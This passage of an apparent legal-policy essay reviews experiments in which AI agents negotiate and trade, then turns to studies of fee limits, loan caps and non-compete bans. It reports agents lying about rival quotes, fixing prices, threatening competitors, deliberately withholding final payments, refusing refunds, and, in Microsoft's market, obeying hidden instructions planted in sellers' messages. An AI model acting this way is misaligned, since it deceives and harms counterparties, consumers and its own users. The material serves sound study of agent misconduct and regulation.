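Anthropic asked participants to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 being the fairest. The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly either. Anthropic concluded that people represented by Haiku, the weaker model, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it seems. Anthropic describes a score of 1 as unfair to one party and a score of 7 as unfair to the other. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, Haiku users who felt cheated as buyers and those who felt cheated as sellers would pull the average in opposite directions, so it could stay near 4 even if all of them had noticed their disadvantage.

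Participants also ranked the four markets by what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. This difference is not statistically significant, which would have required at least 20 of the 28 to prefer Opus.

Still, most people probably wouldn't notice such a gap in real life. These participants saw all four sets of results side by side, and 11 of the 28 still preferred what the weaker agent had got them. An ordinary customer sees only one result, so someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65. A missed sale is even harder to notice, and rules on unfair terms can't help because there is no contract to apply them to.

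### How a list price protects buyers

Weak sellers lost more than weak buyers in an earlier set of simulations by Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, which used models that newer ones have since replaced. Both agents knew the retail price of a product, such as a phone, a car or a house, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets:

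- 20% above the retail price
- the retail price
- halfway between the retail price and the wholesale cost
- the wholesale cost
- 20% below the wholesale cost.

Nine models bargained with each other as both buyers and sellers. When the weak model GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model made a difference of only 2.6 points.

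Zhu and colleagues then compared mixed pairs with deals in which a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, took both sides. Buyers with weak models paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with weak models received 7% to 14% less. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so houses dominate these figures. Two percent of that average is nearly $30,000.

The public retail price probably explains much of the asymmetry. A buyer's agent that can see the usual price has little reason to pay more, however badly it bargains, while a seller's agent that bargains carelessly can give away the whole profit. The tenant would lose this protection in (c) if the seller quoted every buyer a different price and published none.

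Newer models' results also depend on whether they are buying or selling. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 of these models, including Claude Opus 4.7, and every one got better terms as a seller than as a buyer, although they closed slightly fewer deals when selling.

Some buying agents also agreed to pay more than their users had. A small model from the Chinese company Alibaba did this in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6%, compared with 0.5% for the best of the DeepSeek models. None of the nine models did this when the budget was at or above the retail price, so the breaches affected only users who had less than that to spend. The tenant, who has $400 and wants a fridge that costs the seller $450, is in that position. A card limit would block the payment but might not undo the contract, and the tenant could then owe money they don't have.

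With several models, when the buyer's budget was above the retail price, the seller's agent asked how much the buyer could spend, the buyer's agent told it, and the price rose above the list price. Average discounts also shrank by nearly nine percentage points as budgets grew, partly because a buyer with very little money can complete a purchase only at a large discount.

### Patience matters more than the model

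In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between suppliers' and retailers' agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents had to agree on how many units the retailer would buy and the total price. Only the retailer's agent knew whether demand was high or low. If the agents did not agree within ten rounds, both sides got nothing.

In one part of the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bargained with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the total gain.

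| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52.3% | 41.9% |

Averaged over both roles, GPT-5.2 kept about 59% of the gain when it faced GPT-5-mini. It earned $931 when it sold to GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. The stronger model earned more mostly by holding out longer. Mixed pairs produced about as much total gain as equal pairs, so the capability gap mainly affected how the gain was split.

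General ability was a poor predictor of bargaining success when the two models came from different companies. Alibaba's most capable model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. Someone who paid for a highly rated agent could therefore still get a weak negotiator.

The agents' patience affected the outcome more than the model's size or maker did. Liang and Xu told each agent how fast a deal would lose value for it. At a setting of 0.9, a deal worth $100 now was worth $90 a round later, and at 0.4 it was worth $40. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini bargained, buyers kept about 67% of the gain if they were the more patient side and about 26% if the seller was. Changing which side was more patient thus moved the buyers' share by 41 points, while changing which side had the better model moved it by 17. By this measure, the tenant in (c) loses more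 from being in a hurry than from having a cheap agent.

Because this setting is only an instruction, the tenant could partly fix the problem for free by telling the agent to bargain as if there were no rush. This would not have worked in the experiment, where each agent knew the other's true setting, but a real seller's agent has to guess from clues such as a request for same-day delivery. Holding out is still risky for a tenant who needs the fridge to store insulin.

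The oldest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although they had been instructed to refuse. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the most capable models. Nearly all the loss-making contracts involved two models that do not reason before they answer. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. A version for shoppers could compare each price with the usual one before the agent accepts, which would catch (c) even if the agent negotiates poorly.

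### What users can do about a weak agent

In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, which suggests that better instructions may not make up for a cheap model. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid no less. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices.

Other experiments suggest that instructions can matter. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes a study by Imas and colleagues in which results varied more when people wrote instructions for their own agents than when they bargained with each other directly. Liang and Xu also cite a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations in which the strategy written into the prompt was a central factor. The findings may be compatible, because "negotiate hard" contains much less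 guidance than a detailed strategy. If so, people who are good at writing strategies will gain an advantage that others can't easily buy.

Users also gain by staying involved in the negotiation. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight newer models. In some of them, a simulated user on one side answered the agent's questions and approved the final deal. That side gained 13.7% more on average than a side whose agent worked alone from written instructions. When the user took part only in a conversation at the start, the gain was 7.0%. When the user gave only replies such as "I'll leave it to you", there was no gain.

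This casts some doubt on article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act, which relies on confirmation just before a purchase. A tenant who approves every request without thinking would get no better price. A rule requiring agents to ask about needs and limits before bargaining might help more, and it would suit people who can't answer messages at work.

However, the results varied widely around the average. An active user raised the gain by 36% in a simple negotiation over one price but made no clear difference in two games where the sides had to find useful swaps. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the newer models, gained only 1.7%, which was not statistically significant, so some agents may need much less supervision than others.

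### When a strong agent helps other people

In a negotiation over price alone, one side's loss is the other side's gain, but other bargains leave more room for both to benefit. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. The players valued the colours differently, so a swap could benefit both sides. Depending on the game, players could get suggestions from an AI adviser, ask an AI coach to comment on their proposals, or let an AI delegate act for them.

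Groups gained significantly more only when they had delegates. Players who weren't using one also gained, by 21.6%, because the delegates proposed better swaps. This fits Krier's hope that agents will find deals people miss. But every player in that game could have used a delegate, so no one went without one for lack of money. A fridge sale also offers fewer useful swaps than the game, apart from details such as the delivery date.

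Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, studied people who never get an agent. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, the hidden fees these people pay fund everyone else's discount, and they could pay still more once sellers raise prices to make up for the fees that agents avoid. Huang and Xiao tested this in a simulated car rental market in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six sellers. The rental contract included a refuelling fee and a fee of up to $12 for a preselected add-on, which a renter or assistant could cancel online.

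The half of the renters who received assistants spent $13.70 a day less while the sellers' terms stayed fixed, and $8.70 less after the sellers adjusted them. The sellers raised the daily rate by $4.40 but cut their fees. Renters who never had an assistant paid about 40 cents a day more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Huang and Xiao had forecast that these renters would pay $3.60 more.

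Renters had more trouble acting on the terms than reading them. They read the terms on 83% of days but cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals. Assistants with permission to cancel raised that to 97%. When a seller accepted cancellations only by phone, the success rate with an assistant fell to 13%. Real people read contracts far less often than these simulated renters, so the dollar figures are not forecasts. But the phone result supports the Digital Fairness Act's requirement for online cancellation, as long as sellers must also let software cancel online.

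Huang and Xiao also came close to testing a restriction on terms. In six markets, they had a pricing program set fees instead of the sellers. Sellers then charged no fees 89% of the time, up from 19%, though the program dropped the fees because they were no longer profitable, not because of a legal ban. The saving from having an assistant fell from $10.40 a day to $5.10. As in the exit-fee example, most of that change came at the expense of people with strong agents. Renters with assistants paid $3.80 more, while the same renters in a market without assistants paid $1.50 less.

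### Whether an unequal price is unfair

It is hard to say whether $38 was an unfair price for the folding bike. Wertheimer's test for a fair price is what the item would fetch in a competitive market, but a broken second-hand bike has no obvious market price. People have always haggled with unequal skill, and courts don't undo a sale because one side was better at it. The average gaps in these experiments are also much smaller than those that have led courts to intervene, such as the $900 charged for a $300 freezer in *Jones*.

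Small gaps matter more if the same people lose every time. Suppose a better agent costs $150 a year, and a tenant buys $3,000 of goods a year through an agent while a richer neighbour buys $30,000. If the better agent saves 12%, roughly the buyers' gap in Anthropic's market, the tenant saves $360 and the neighbour $3,600, so both should buy it. If it saves only 2%, as in the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, the neighbour saves $600 but the tenant only $60. The tenant should then keep the weaker agent, and would continue to pay more than the neighbour for the same goods.

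No single purchase in that example is grossly unfair, which suggests that contract law is the wrong tool for the problem. A public agent or a voucher would help more. The experiments can't show how common the problem would be, because none of them gave the weaker agents to poorer people.

The case for a restriction is stronger when a seller deliberately looks for weak agents. No participant in Anthropic's market knew who had Haiku, so those with Opus were lucky. A shop whose software recognises a weak agent and raises its opening price takes advantage of a vulnerability it knows about, which is close to what Wertheimer and Stone object to. A law could forbid that practice and still let people benefit from a good negotiator.

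### Rules for losses that nobody sees

A rule that relies on complaints will miss most of these losses, because people have to suspect a bad deal before they complain about it. Disclosure could help, depending on what people disclose and to whom.

Telling a seller that it faces an AI agent could backfire. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports an experiment in which human players opened by offering 3.33 points to opponents labelled human but only 2.39 to opponents labelled AI, or 28% less. AI players also offered less to opponents labelled AI.

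As another remedy, Pattison and colleagues mention giving agents credentials so that each deals only with others of similar ability. This might work in a second-hand market with many traders. It would be much less useful to a tenant who needs a fridge from a chain with a strong agent, since the tenant would have to get a stronger agent or shop elsewhere. Dishonest sellers could also use the credentials to identify buyers with weak agents and overcharge them.

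A regulator could instead ban the strongest models from bargaining. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, used records of about 80,000 games between 13 models to calculate how such a policy might work. Their imaginary regulator chooses the bargaining rules, such as how many rounds to allow, that give the fairest result. Each side then picks its best model.

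In one example, a new model would have made the existing rules less fair, so the regulator changed them. Nobody used the new model under the new rules, yet one side's payoff rose from 0.49 to 0.52 and the other's fell from 0.50 to 0.46. A company could therefore gain by releasing a model that nobody uses. Among releases that helped one side and hurt the other in these games, the share in which nobody used the new model rose from 25.0% to 40.6% when the regulator could ban one model. The share eventually fell when the regulator could ban many models, so a narrow ban may be worse than no ban.

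Those results are calculations, and none of these experiments made agents bargain under a legal price cap or a ban on a particular term. The designs would be easy to adapt to test such rules, though. A regulator could also use them to look for overcharging by sending a strong agent and a weak one to the same seller for the same item and comparing the prices. Anthropic needed only 44 items to detect an average difference of $3.64. The regulator would not need the seller's code, a complaint or proof of intent.

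A difference in the final price would not prove wrongdoing, because the stronger agent might have haggled better. But haggling can't be the reason if both agents send the same first message from similar accounts and the seller repeatedly gives the weaker one a higher opening price.

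## Experiments in which agents pressure, deceive, collude or break agreements

In experiments during 2026, AI agents lied about rival offers, fixed prices with competitors, and took payment and then stopped delivering. The right legal response depends on the cause. If agents behave this way because their users tell them to maximise profit, the law could put duties on users. If some models do it and others don't when given the same goal, the duties belong with the companies that provide the agents. If the conduct succeeds because the agent on the other side is easy to cheat, limits on the deals themselves make more sense.

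### Withholding the last payment

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) simulated a catering business. A customer's agent and a caterer's agent had up to 50 rounds to agree, in ordinary English, on prices, five deliveries and six payments. They then carried out the contract over 11 weeks, with payments in odd weeks and deliveries in even weeks. Ingredient prices varied, and some ingredients spoiled or never arrived. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

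The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts weren't good for both sides. Unless the researchers told them to, the agents never included a clause on what would happen if a delivery fell short.

To test whether agents keep their contracts, the researchers generated 180 contracts of their own and paired each model with a scripted partner. When the partner kept to the contract, the share of games in which the model broke it first ranged from 16% for Gemini as the caterer to 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer.

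As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last of its six payments. It complied on 83% of its turns, or about five payments in six. The last payment falls due in week 11, after the final delivery, when the caterer can no longer respond. GPT-5.6 Sol ended up about $22 better off than a scripted customer that kept the contract. As the caterer, it broke the contract in only 29% of games. A caterer that skips the week 10 delivery may lose the week 11 payment, which probably explains much of the difference.

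Some breaches were accidents. An analysis of the models' written reasoning classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate but only 55.6% of the caterers'. Even a scripted caterer that always tried to comply failed in 2.8% of games. But bad luck can't explain most breaches, because agents broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones.

The simulation had no courts or refunds, and no future business to lose. A real customer who kept the last payment would risk a lawsuit, though few caterers would sue over $22. An escrow service, which holds the customer's money until the caterer delivers, would remove the temptation without a lawsuit.

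The caterers' breaches suggest a risk in (b), the $1 fridge with a five-year service contract. In one game, a Claude Opus 5 caterer delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then deliberately stopped. The fridge seller's agent would have the same reason to stop repairs once they cost more than the tenant's remaining payments. To leave the contract without paying $600, the tenant would have to prove that the seller had broken it.

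### One added instruction

The researchers told each agent to maximise its own gain and mentioned no penalty for breaking the contract. When they added a ban on being the first to break it, or told the agents they would deal with each other again, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. Most of the breaches were therefore due to the instruction to maximise gain, or at least to the lack of any instruction against breaking the contract.

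With the added instructions, customers' gains fell towards those of the scripted customer that complied, and caterers' gains fell well below the scripted caterer's. A firm that tells its agent to keep its word would therefore earn less than a competitor that doesn't. Sajja and Zimmermann conclude that real incentives will be necessary, because users might otherwise encourage their agents to break contracts.

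A duty on users to give their agents such an instruction would suit large firms, which write detailed instructions and can check how their agents behave. A tenant is unlikely to think of adding one. Providers could build the instruction into every agent, and the law could stop users from removing it. Attribution already makes the user liable for a breach, so the extra duty would matter most where the victim's loss is too small to justify suing.

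### Contracts that carry themselves out

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of making agreements binding. In its game, two agents cross a board of red and blue squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One agent has red chips and the other has blue. An agent that reaches the far corner scores 20 points, plus five for every chip it has left.

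The agents can promise to pay for each other's squares later, but nothing forces them to keep these promises. In some versions, they can negotiate a contract first. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. All six are well behind the best models of late 2026.

| Available to the agents | Both reach the corner | Separate promises broken |
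|---|---|---|
| Promises only | 60% | 32% |
| Contract about squares, run by code | 79% | 29% |
| Contract about squares, in plain English | 57% | 33% |
| Contract about points, run by code | 62% | 30% |

The code-run contract about squares worked best. When an agent stepped on a square that its partner had agreed to cover, the program took a chip from the partner. A partner that had run out of chips scored zero.

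With the plain-English contract, another AI model read the whole negotiation and decided which moves the contract covered. It made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves, but the contract discouraged further trade. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, the contracts covered only about 1.3 squares per agent. Yet agents with plain-English contracts proposed less than half as many extra trades as those with code-run contracts, and they usually cited the contract when they refused a trade.

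The agents broke about 30% of their separate promises whichever contract they had. The code-run contract helped by reducing how many promises they had to rely on, but it didn't make them more trustworthy.

### Pressing a weaker party

On half of the boards, the stronger agent could finish alone but the weaker one needed help. On those boards, the code-run contract about squares raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger agent's. Enforcement can therefore help the weaker side more than the stronger one, as long as the terms are reasonably balanced.

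Contracts about points were much less balanced than contracts about squares. Under a points contract, an agent that finished could owe its partner up to 20 points. In 39% of the points contracts on unequal boards, only one side stood to receive anything, and for two of Alibaba's models the figure was 74%. By contrast, 49% of the contracts about squares gave each side the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger agents may not have worked out how to use their advantage when bargaining over squares. If so, the weaker side could get worse terms as models get better at planning.

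Ultimatums were associated with better results for the stronger agent. When it made a take-it-or-leave-it offer about points, it stood to receive an average of 7.4 points more than it might have to give. The ultimatum may not have caused all of that gain, because agents chose when to make one.

Under Wertheimer's test, these ultimatums are hard bargaining rather than coercion, because the weaker agent has no right to the other's chips. A ban on threats like (a), in which the seller threatens to disable the tenant's other appliance, wouldn't cover them.

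In a test with GPT-4.1, the stronger agent negotiated a net 12.9 points when each side could see the other's chips and best route, but only 5.1 when neither could. This suggests that limiting what the seller's agent may find out about the tenant could reduce the overcharge in (c), the $900 price for a tenant in a hurry, without a court having to decide what a fair price is.

### Price-fixing between vending machines

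Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. In another version, called Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email each other.

Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in one series of Arena games. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle (each bottle cost them $1.50), then charged $2.14 itself. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the price the next day, GPT-5.6 Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

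Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its Arena games. It also broke 11 agreements with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. A count of broken agreements is a poor measure of harm, because breaking a price-fixing agreement can lower prices for shoppers, while breaking a catering contract harms the caterer.

Courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, which makes it harder for the members of a cartel to trust each other. The automatic enforcement that helped agents cross the board would weaken this safeguard. Suppose three sellers' agents each put down a deposit, and a program takes the deposit of any agent that charges less than $2.15. The program would enforce the agreement even though the contract was void. Competition authorities would need to act against both the sellers and whoever ran the program.

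Some agents tried to gain control over their rivals. Opus 5 began selling goods wholesale, offered competitors discounts only if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Consumer law wouldn't apply to such an agreement, because it would make one business dependent on another. A threat to cut prices isn't coercive under Wertheimer's test, because nobody is entitled to be free from competition. Competition law is better suited to that threat, because its purpose was to control prices.

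An earlier Vending-Bench Arena game also produced a deal like (c). Claude Opus 4.6 detected that a rival run by GPT-5.2 badly needed stock and sold it some at markups of up to 75%. Few courts would undo the sale, because the rival was free to buy elsewhere.

### False quotes and missing refunds

Agents lied to suppliers to pay less. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. It told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, which the supplier matched, a saving of 26%. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up, which excludes ordinary memory errors.

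According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 won a 40% discount from a supplier by claiming to be an exclusive customer, although it had also ordered from the supplier's competitors. The business magazine Inc. reports that the model also misled its rivals into using more expensive suppliers.

A lie that persuades someone to make a contract usually makes the contract voidable in English and American law. But a supplier that matches a fake competing quote can't cancel if it never discovers the lie. It could ask to see the quote before matching it, and signed records like those in Google's shopping protocol would make the quote hard to fake.

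The simulation rewards some conduct that a real market would punish. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games. Real customers could dispute a charge with their bank or warn other people. The simulated management accepted complaints but never acted on them, whereas price-fixing can be prosecuted as a crime in the United States.

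The models also knew that they were in a simulation, and might have treated it as a game. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss the results. He argues, according to Inc. Russia, that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet established that AI models can. His argument is a good reason to worry about the conduct, but it doesn't show that the rates would be the same in real shops.

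### The same goal with different models

The instructions were partly to blame. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model was told to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". Most shopkeepers would probably word their instructions more carefully. If one did give an instruction like this, it would be useful evidence in court of what the shopkeeper wanted.

But models with the same profit goal behaved differently. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and earned $14,428. GPT-6 Astra, from the same company, never lied and had the highest average balance, $15,515, so the goal didn't require dishonesty.

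A provider's models can also behave differently from one version to the next. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 deceived others. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found no deception by Opus 4.8 and fewer cartels, but deception returned with Fable 5. Opus 5 colluded in every Arena game. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. If providers have to test their agents, they should test every new version for several kinds of misconduct.

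Some of these comparisons rest on very few games. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also faced different rivals in the Arena games, though the one that turned down collusion about thirty times clearly had chances to collude. Collusion has also appeared outside vending-machine simulations. Knudsen (2026), in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»*, reports that an Anthropic experiment with several agents led to price coordination and sabotage.

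Knowing the law didn't reliably stop the models from moving towards price-fixing. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, but later moved towards similar schemes. According to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing in AI safety*, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then pursued it as "market stabilization".

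A provider could design its agents to stop and alert the user when their reasoning identifies a likely offence. The alert would also give somebody at the firm the kind of knowledge the court looked for in *Quoine*. The safeguard works only if the model's written reasoning mentions the possible offence, and Fable 5's change of wording suggests that a simple filter could easily miss such a mention.

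### Agents that are easy to cheat

Honest agents can still be bad at protecting their users. Opus 4.8, the model that Andon Labs found did not deceive anyone, wired money to scam suppliers. Agents that are willing to break contracts can also leave their users exposed to losses. In the catering experiment, Opus 5 broke contracts more often than any other caterer, but when its customer never paid, it kept spending money on the order and lost an average of $19.60. GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing in the same position.

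Microsoft researchers found other weaknesses in the agents they tested in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market they released in 2025, where customers' agents bought from businesses' agents. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. Some businesses also hid instructions to the customer's agent in their messages. GPT-4o and some smaller models then sent all their payments to those businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the instructions.

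Providers can fix some of these faults, for example by making an agent collect several offers before it accepts one. Sellers can exploit the first-offer bias without lying or breaking any agreement, so a duty of honesty on their agents wouldn't prevent this. Hidden instructions have no honest use, so a law could let the buyer cancel any purchase obtained with them, with only the seller's message needed as proof. A fine would still be necessary, since many buyers would never look at the messages their agents had read.

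## Studies of human markets where contract terms were restricted

No country has restricted AI agents' contracts for long enough to show who gains and loses. Similar restrictions on people's contracts are much older, and economists have studied several by comparing people covered by a new law with similar people who were not. Limits on hidden card fees and on clauses that stop workers from leaving seem to have helped the weaker party. Price caps on small loans cut off credit to some of the borrowers legislators wanted to protect.

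### Credit card fees

The US CARD Act of 2009 limited the penalty fees banks could charge credit card customers. From February 2010, a bank could charge a fee for exceeding the credit limit only if the customer had agreed to such fees in advance. From August 2010, it generally could not charge more than $25 for a late payment, or $35 if one of the previous six payments had also been late.

Congress left small business cards out of the Act, so researchers could compare them with consumer cards. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) used records of about 160 million accounts at eight large banks. Banks screen applicants for both kinds of card by their personal credit scores, and fees and interest on the two had moved together before the Act. If fees fell on consumer cards but not on business cards after it took effect, the Act was probably the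 cause.

Customers with credit scores below 660, on a scale that runs to 850, saved the most. Their annual fees fell by $57.69 per account, compared with $7.59 for customers with higher scores. Across the whole US market, customers saved about $11.9 billion a year. A low score doesn't necessarily mean a low income, but fees were a heavy burden for customers with low scores. Before the Act, those with scores below 620 paid more in fees than in interest.

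The banks' lobby argued that the Act raised interest charges and made credit harder to get. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of either. Their best estimate is that banks recovered none of the lost fees through interest, although a recovery of up to 61% is consistent with the data. Even at that limit, customers with low scores would have kept about $22 of the $57.69. The records end less than two years after the main limits began, so they can't show whether banks later cut back on credit.

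More than half of the saving for low-score customers came from a reduction in over-limit fees, which they could still agree to pay. That part of the Act was largely a default rule, and it apparently worked because most customers never opted in. A default might protect people less if their agents could waive it during a negotiation.

The Act also made banks print on each statement the monthly payment that would clear the debt in three years. The share of customers paying about that amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this saved customers at most $57 million a year, about 0.5% of what the fee limits saved.

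### Price caps on small loans

A payday loan is a small loan that the borrower repays from the next pay cheque. Lenders in Oregon typically charged $15 per $100 for two weeks. In July 2007 the state limited the charge to about $10 per $100 and required loans to last at least 31 days, so borrowing $300 cost $30 for a month instead of $45 for two weeks. Many lenders left, and the number of licensed outlets fell from 346 at the end of 2006 to 82 by September 2008.

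Zinman (2008), in *Restricting Consumer Credit Access*, compared payday borrowers in Oregon, which capped payday loan rates, with those in neighbouring Washington, which had considered a similar cap but not adopted one. A survey firm interviewed 200 people in each state around the time the cap began, and again five months later.

| | Oregon, before | Oregon, after | Washington, before | Washington, after |
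|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had recently taken a payday loan | 100% | 51% | 100% | 79% |
| Reported a bad outcome | 28% | 35% | 31% | 26% |

Relative to Washington, payday borrowing in Oregon fell by 28 percentage points. Bad outcomes, defined as being unemployed or saying that one's finances had been getting worse or would get worse, rose by 12 points. Many former borrowers seem to have overdrawn their bank accounts or paid bills late instead. Counting overdrafts and late bills, expensive short-term borrowing fell by only 7 to 9 points. Overdraft fees were often $25 to $35 each, so a single small overdraft could cost more than a $100 payday loan.

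There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Payday lenders supplied the borrowers' names, and a foundation they fund paid for the surveys, though it had no control over the paper. Only 6% of the people on the lenders' lists completed the first interview. The result covers just five months and depends heavily on how people felt about their finances. About half of the Oregon borrowers were still getting loans, at the lower price. Zinman notes that credit may have improved for some of them, but the study doesn't measure how much they saved.

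In March 2021, Illinois capped the cost of loans at 36% a year, including fees as well as interest. *Credit for me but not for thee* (Bolen, Elliehausen and Miller, 2023) compared instalment loans there with those in Missouri, which has no cap, for six months before and after the change. The number of loans to borrowers with low credit scores was 38% lower than Missouri's trend predicted. The number to borrowers with good scores was 16% higher, but this increase was not statistically significant in a comparison of counties.

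The average loan to a low-score borrower also grew by 35%. A small loan costs a lender nearly as much to process as a large one, and at 36% interest it earns much less. A $500 loan repaid in equal monthly instalments over a year brings in about $103 in interest, and a $2,900 loan about $596. Bolen and colleagues cite an estimate that lenders break even at about $2,900. Someone who needs $500 may therefore have to borrow far more or go without, even though the law was meant to prevent predatory lending.

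Adam Levitin, a law professor, criticised a draft of the study in *Impact of the Illinois Predatory Loan Prevention Act* (2023). He pointed out that it counts loans, not borrowers. A person who used to take two loans of $1,000 might now take one of $2,000 and be no worse off. The published version reports that total lending to low-score borrowers fell by 14%, which partly supports him. Many payday lenders also don't report to credit bureaus, so the data leave out their customers.

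Levitin was especially critical of the survey that the study used to judge borrowers' financial well-being. A trade association of online lenders emailed about 38,860 customers of firms that had stopped lending in Illinois. Of the 699 who replied, 39% said their finances had got worse and 11% said they had improved. About half said they had paid bills late because they couldn't borrow. The survey had no comparison group in Missouri, and people who miss their lender are probably more likely to reply.

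Losing access to a loan is a harm only if the loan would have helped. In *Payday borrowing and household outcomes*, Baugh calls the evidence on this mixed and lists four studies that concluded payday loans do more harm than good. One of them, which Zinman co-wrote with Scott Carrell, found that US Air Force personnel did their jobs worse where payday loans were available.

A 36% rate cap on loans to military families had little or no effect on most service members' credit health, according to *Do-Nothing Policies Can Do Harm*, an account of Urban Institute research by the lenders' lobby AFSA. There was some evidence that people with the lowest credit scores had less access to credit. *Financial Inclusion without Finance*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes caps, cites evidence that lending to riskier borrowers fell by 24% after Chile lowered its rate caps on loans under $8,000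 by 20 percentage points.

### Clauses that stop workers leaving

A non-compete clause bars a worker from joining or starting a competing firm for some time after leaving a job. Like the $600 exit fee in (b), it makes leaving expensive, but the worker loses wages instead of paying a fee. In January 2008, Oregon made new non-competes unenforceable for hourly workers and for people earning less than the median income of a four-person household.

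In *Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Michael Lipsitz and Evan Starr studied Oregon's ban on non-competes for hourly workers by comparing Oregon with states whose non-compete laws had not changed. The ban raised hourly wages by 2% to 3% on average, including the wages of workers who had not signed a non-compete. If all the gain went to those who had signed one, their pay rose by 14% to 21%. The true figure is probably lower because the ban may also have raised their colleagues' pay.

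*Banning Noncompete Agreements Benefits Low-Wage Workers*, Lipsitz and Starr's ProMarket summary of their Oregon study, reports that the wage gain reached 6% after five years and that moves between jobs rose by 12% to 18%. Employers didn't cut hours, and unemployment fell slightly. Lipsitz and Starr can't rule out that some other change in Oregon raised wages, but wages rose most in the jobs where non-competes were most common, which a general improvement in the state's economy would not explain. The law also required firms to give two weeks' notice of a non-compete before a job began and to pay workers while the clause kept them out of work, so some of the gain may have come from those conditions.

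A newer experiment avoids that problem. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, worked with two finance firms that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters, and randomly varied the pay and whether the contract had a non-compete. *Clause and Effect* reports that removing the non-compete raised movement between the firms by 36% to 52% and workers' total earnings from them by 12% to 17%. It did not increase leaks of the firms' secrets, perhaps because every contract also had a confidentiality clause. Many workers seemed unaware of the non-compete until the firm contacted them after the job had ended. The Capitol Forum, reporting on an earlier draft, puts the loss of earnings among unaware workers at 21%.

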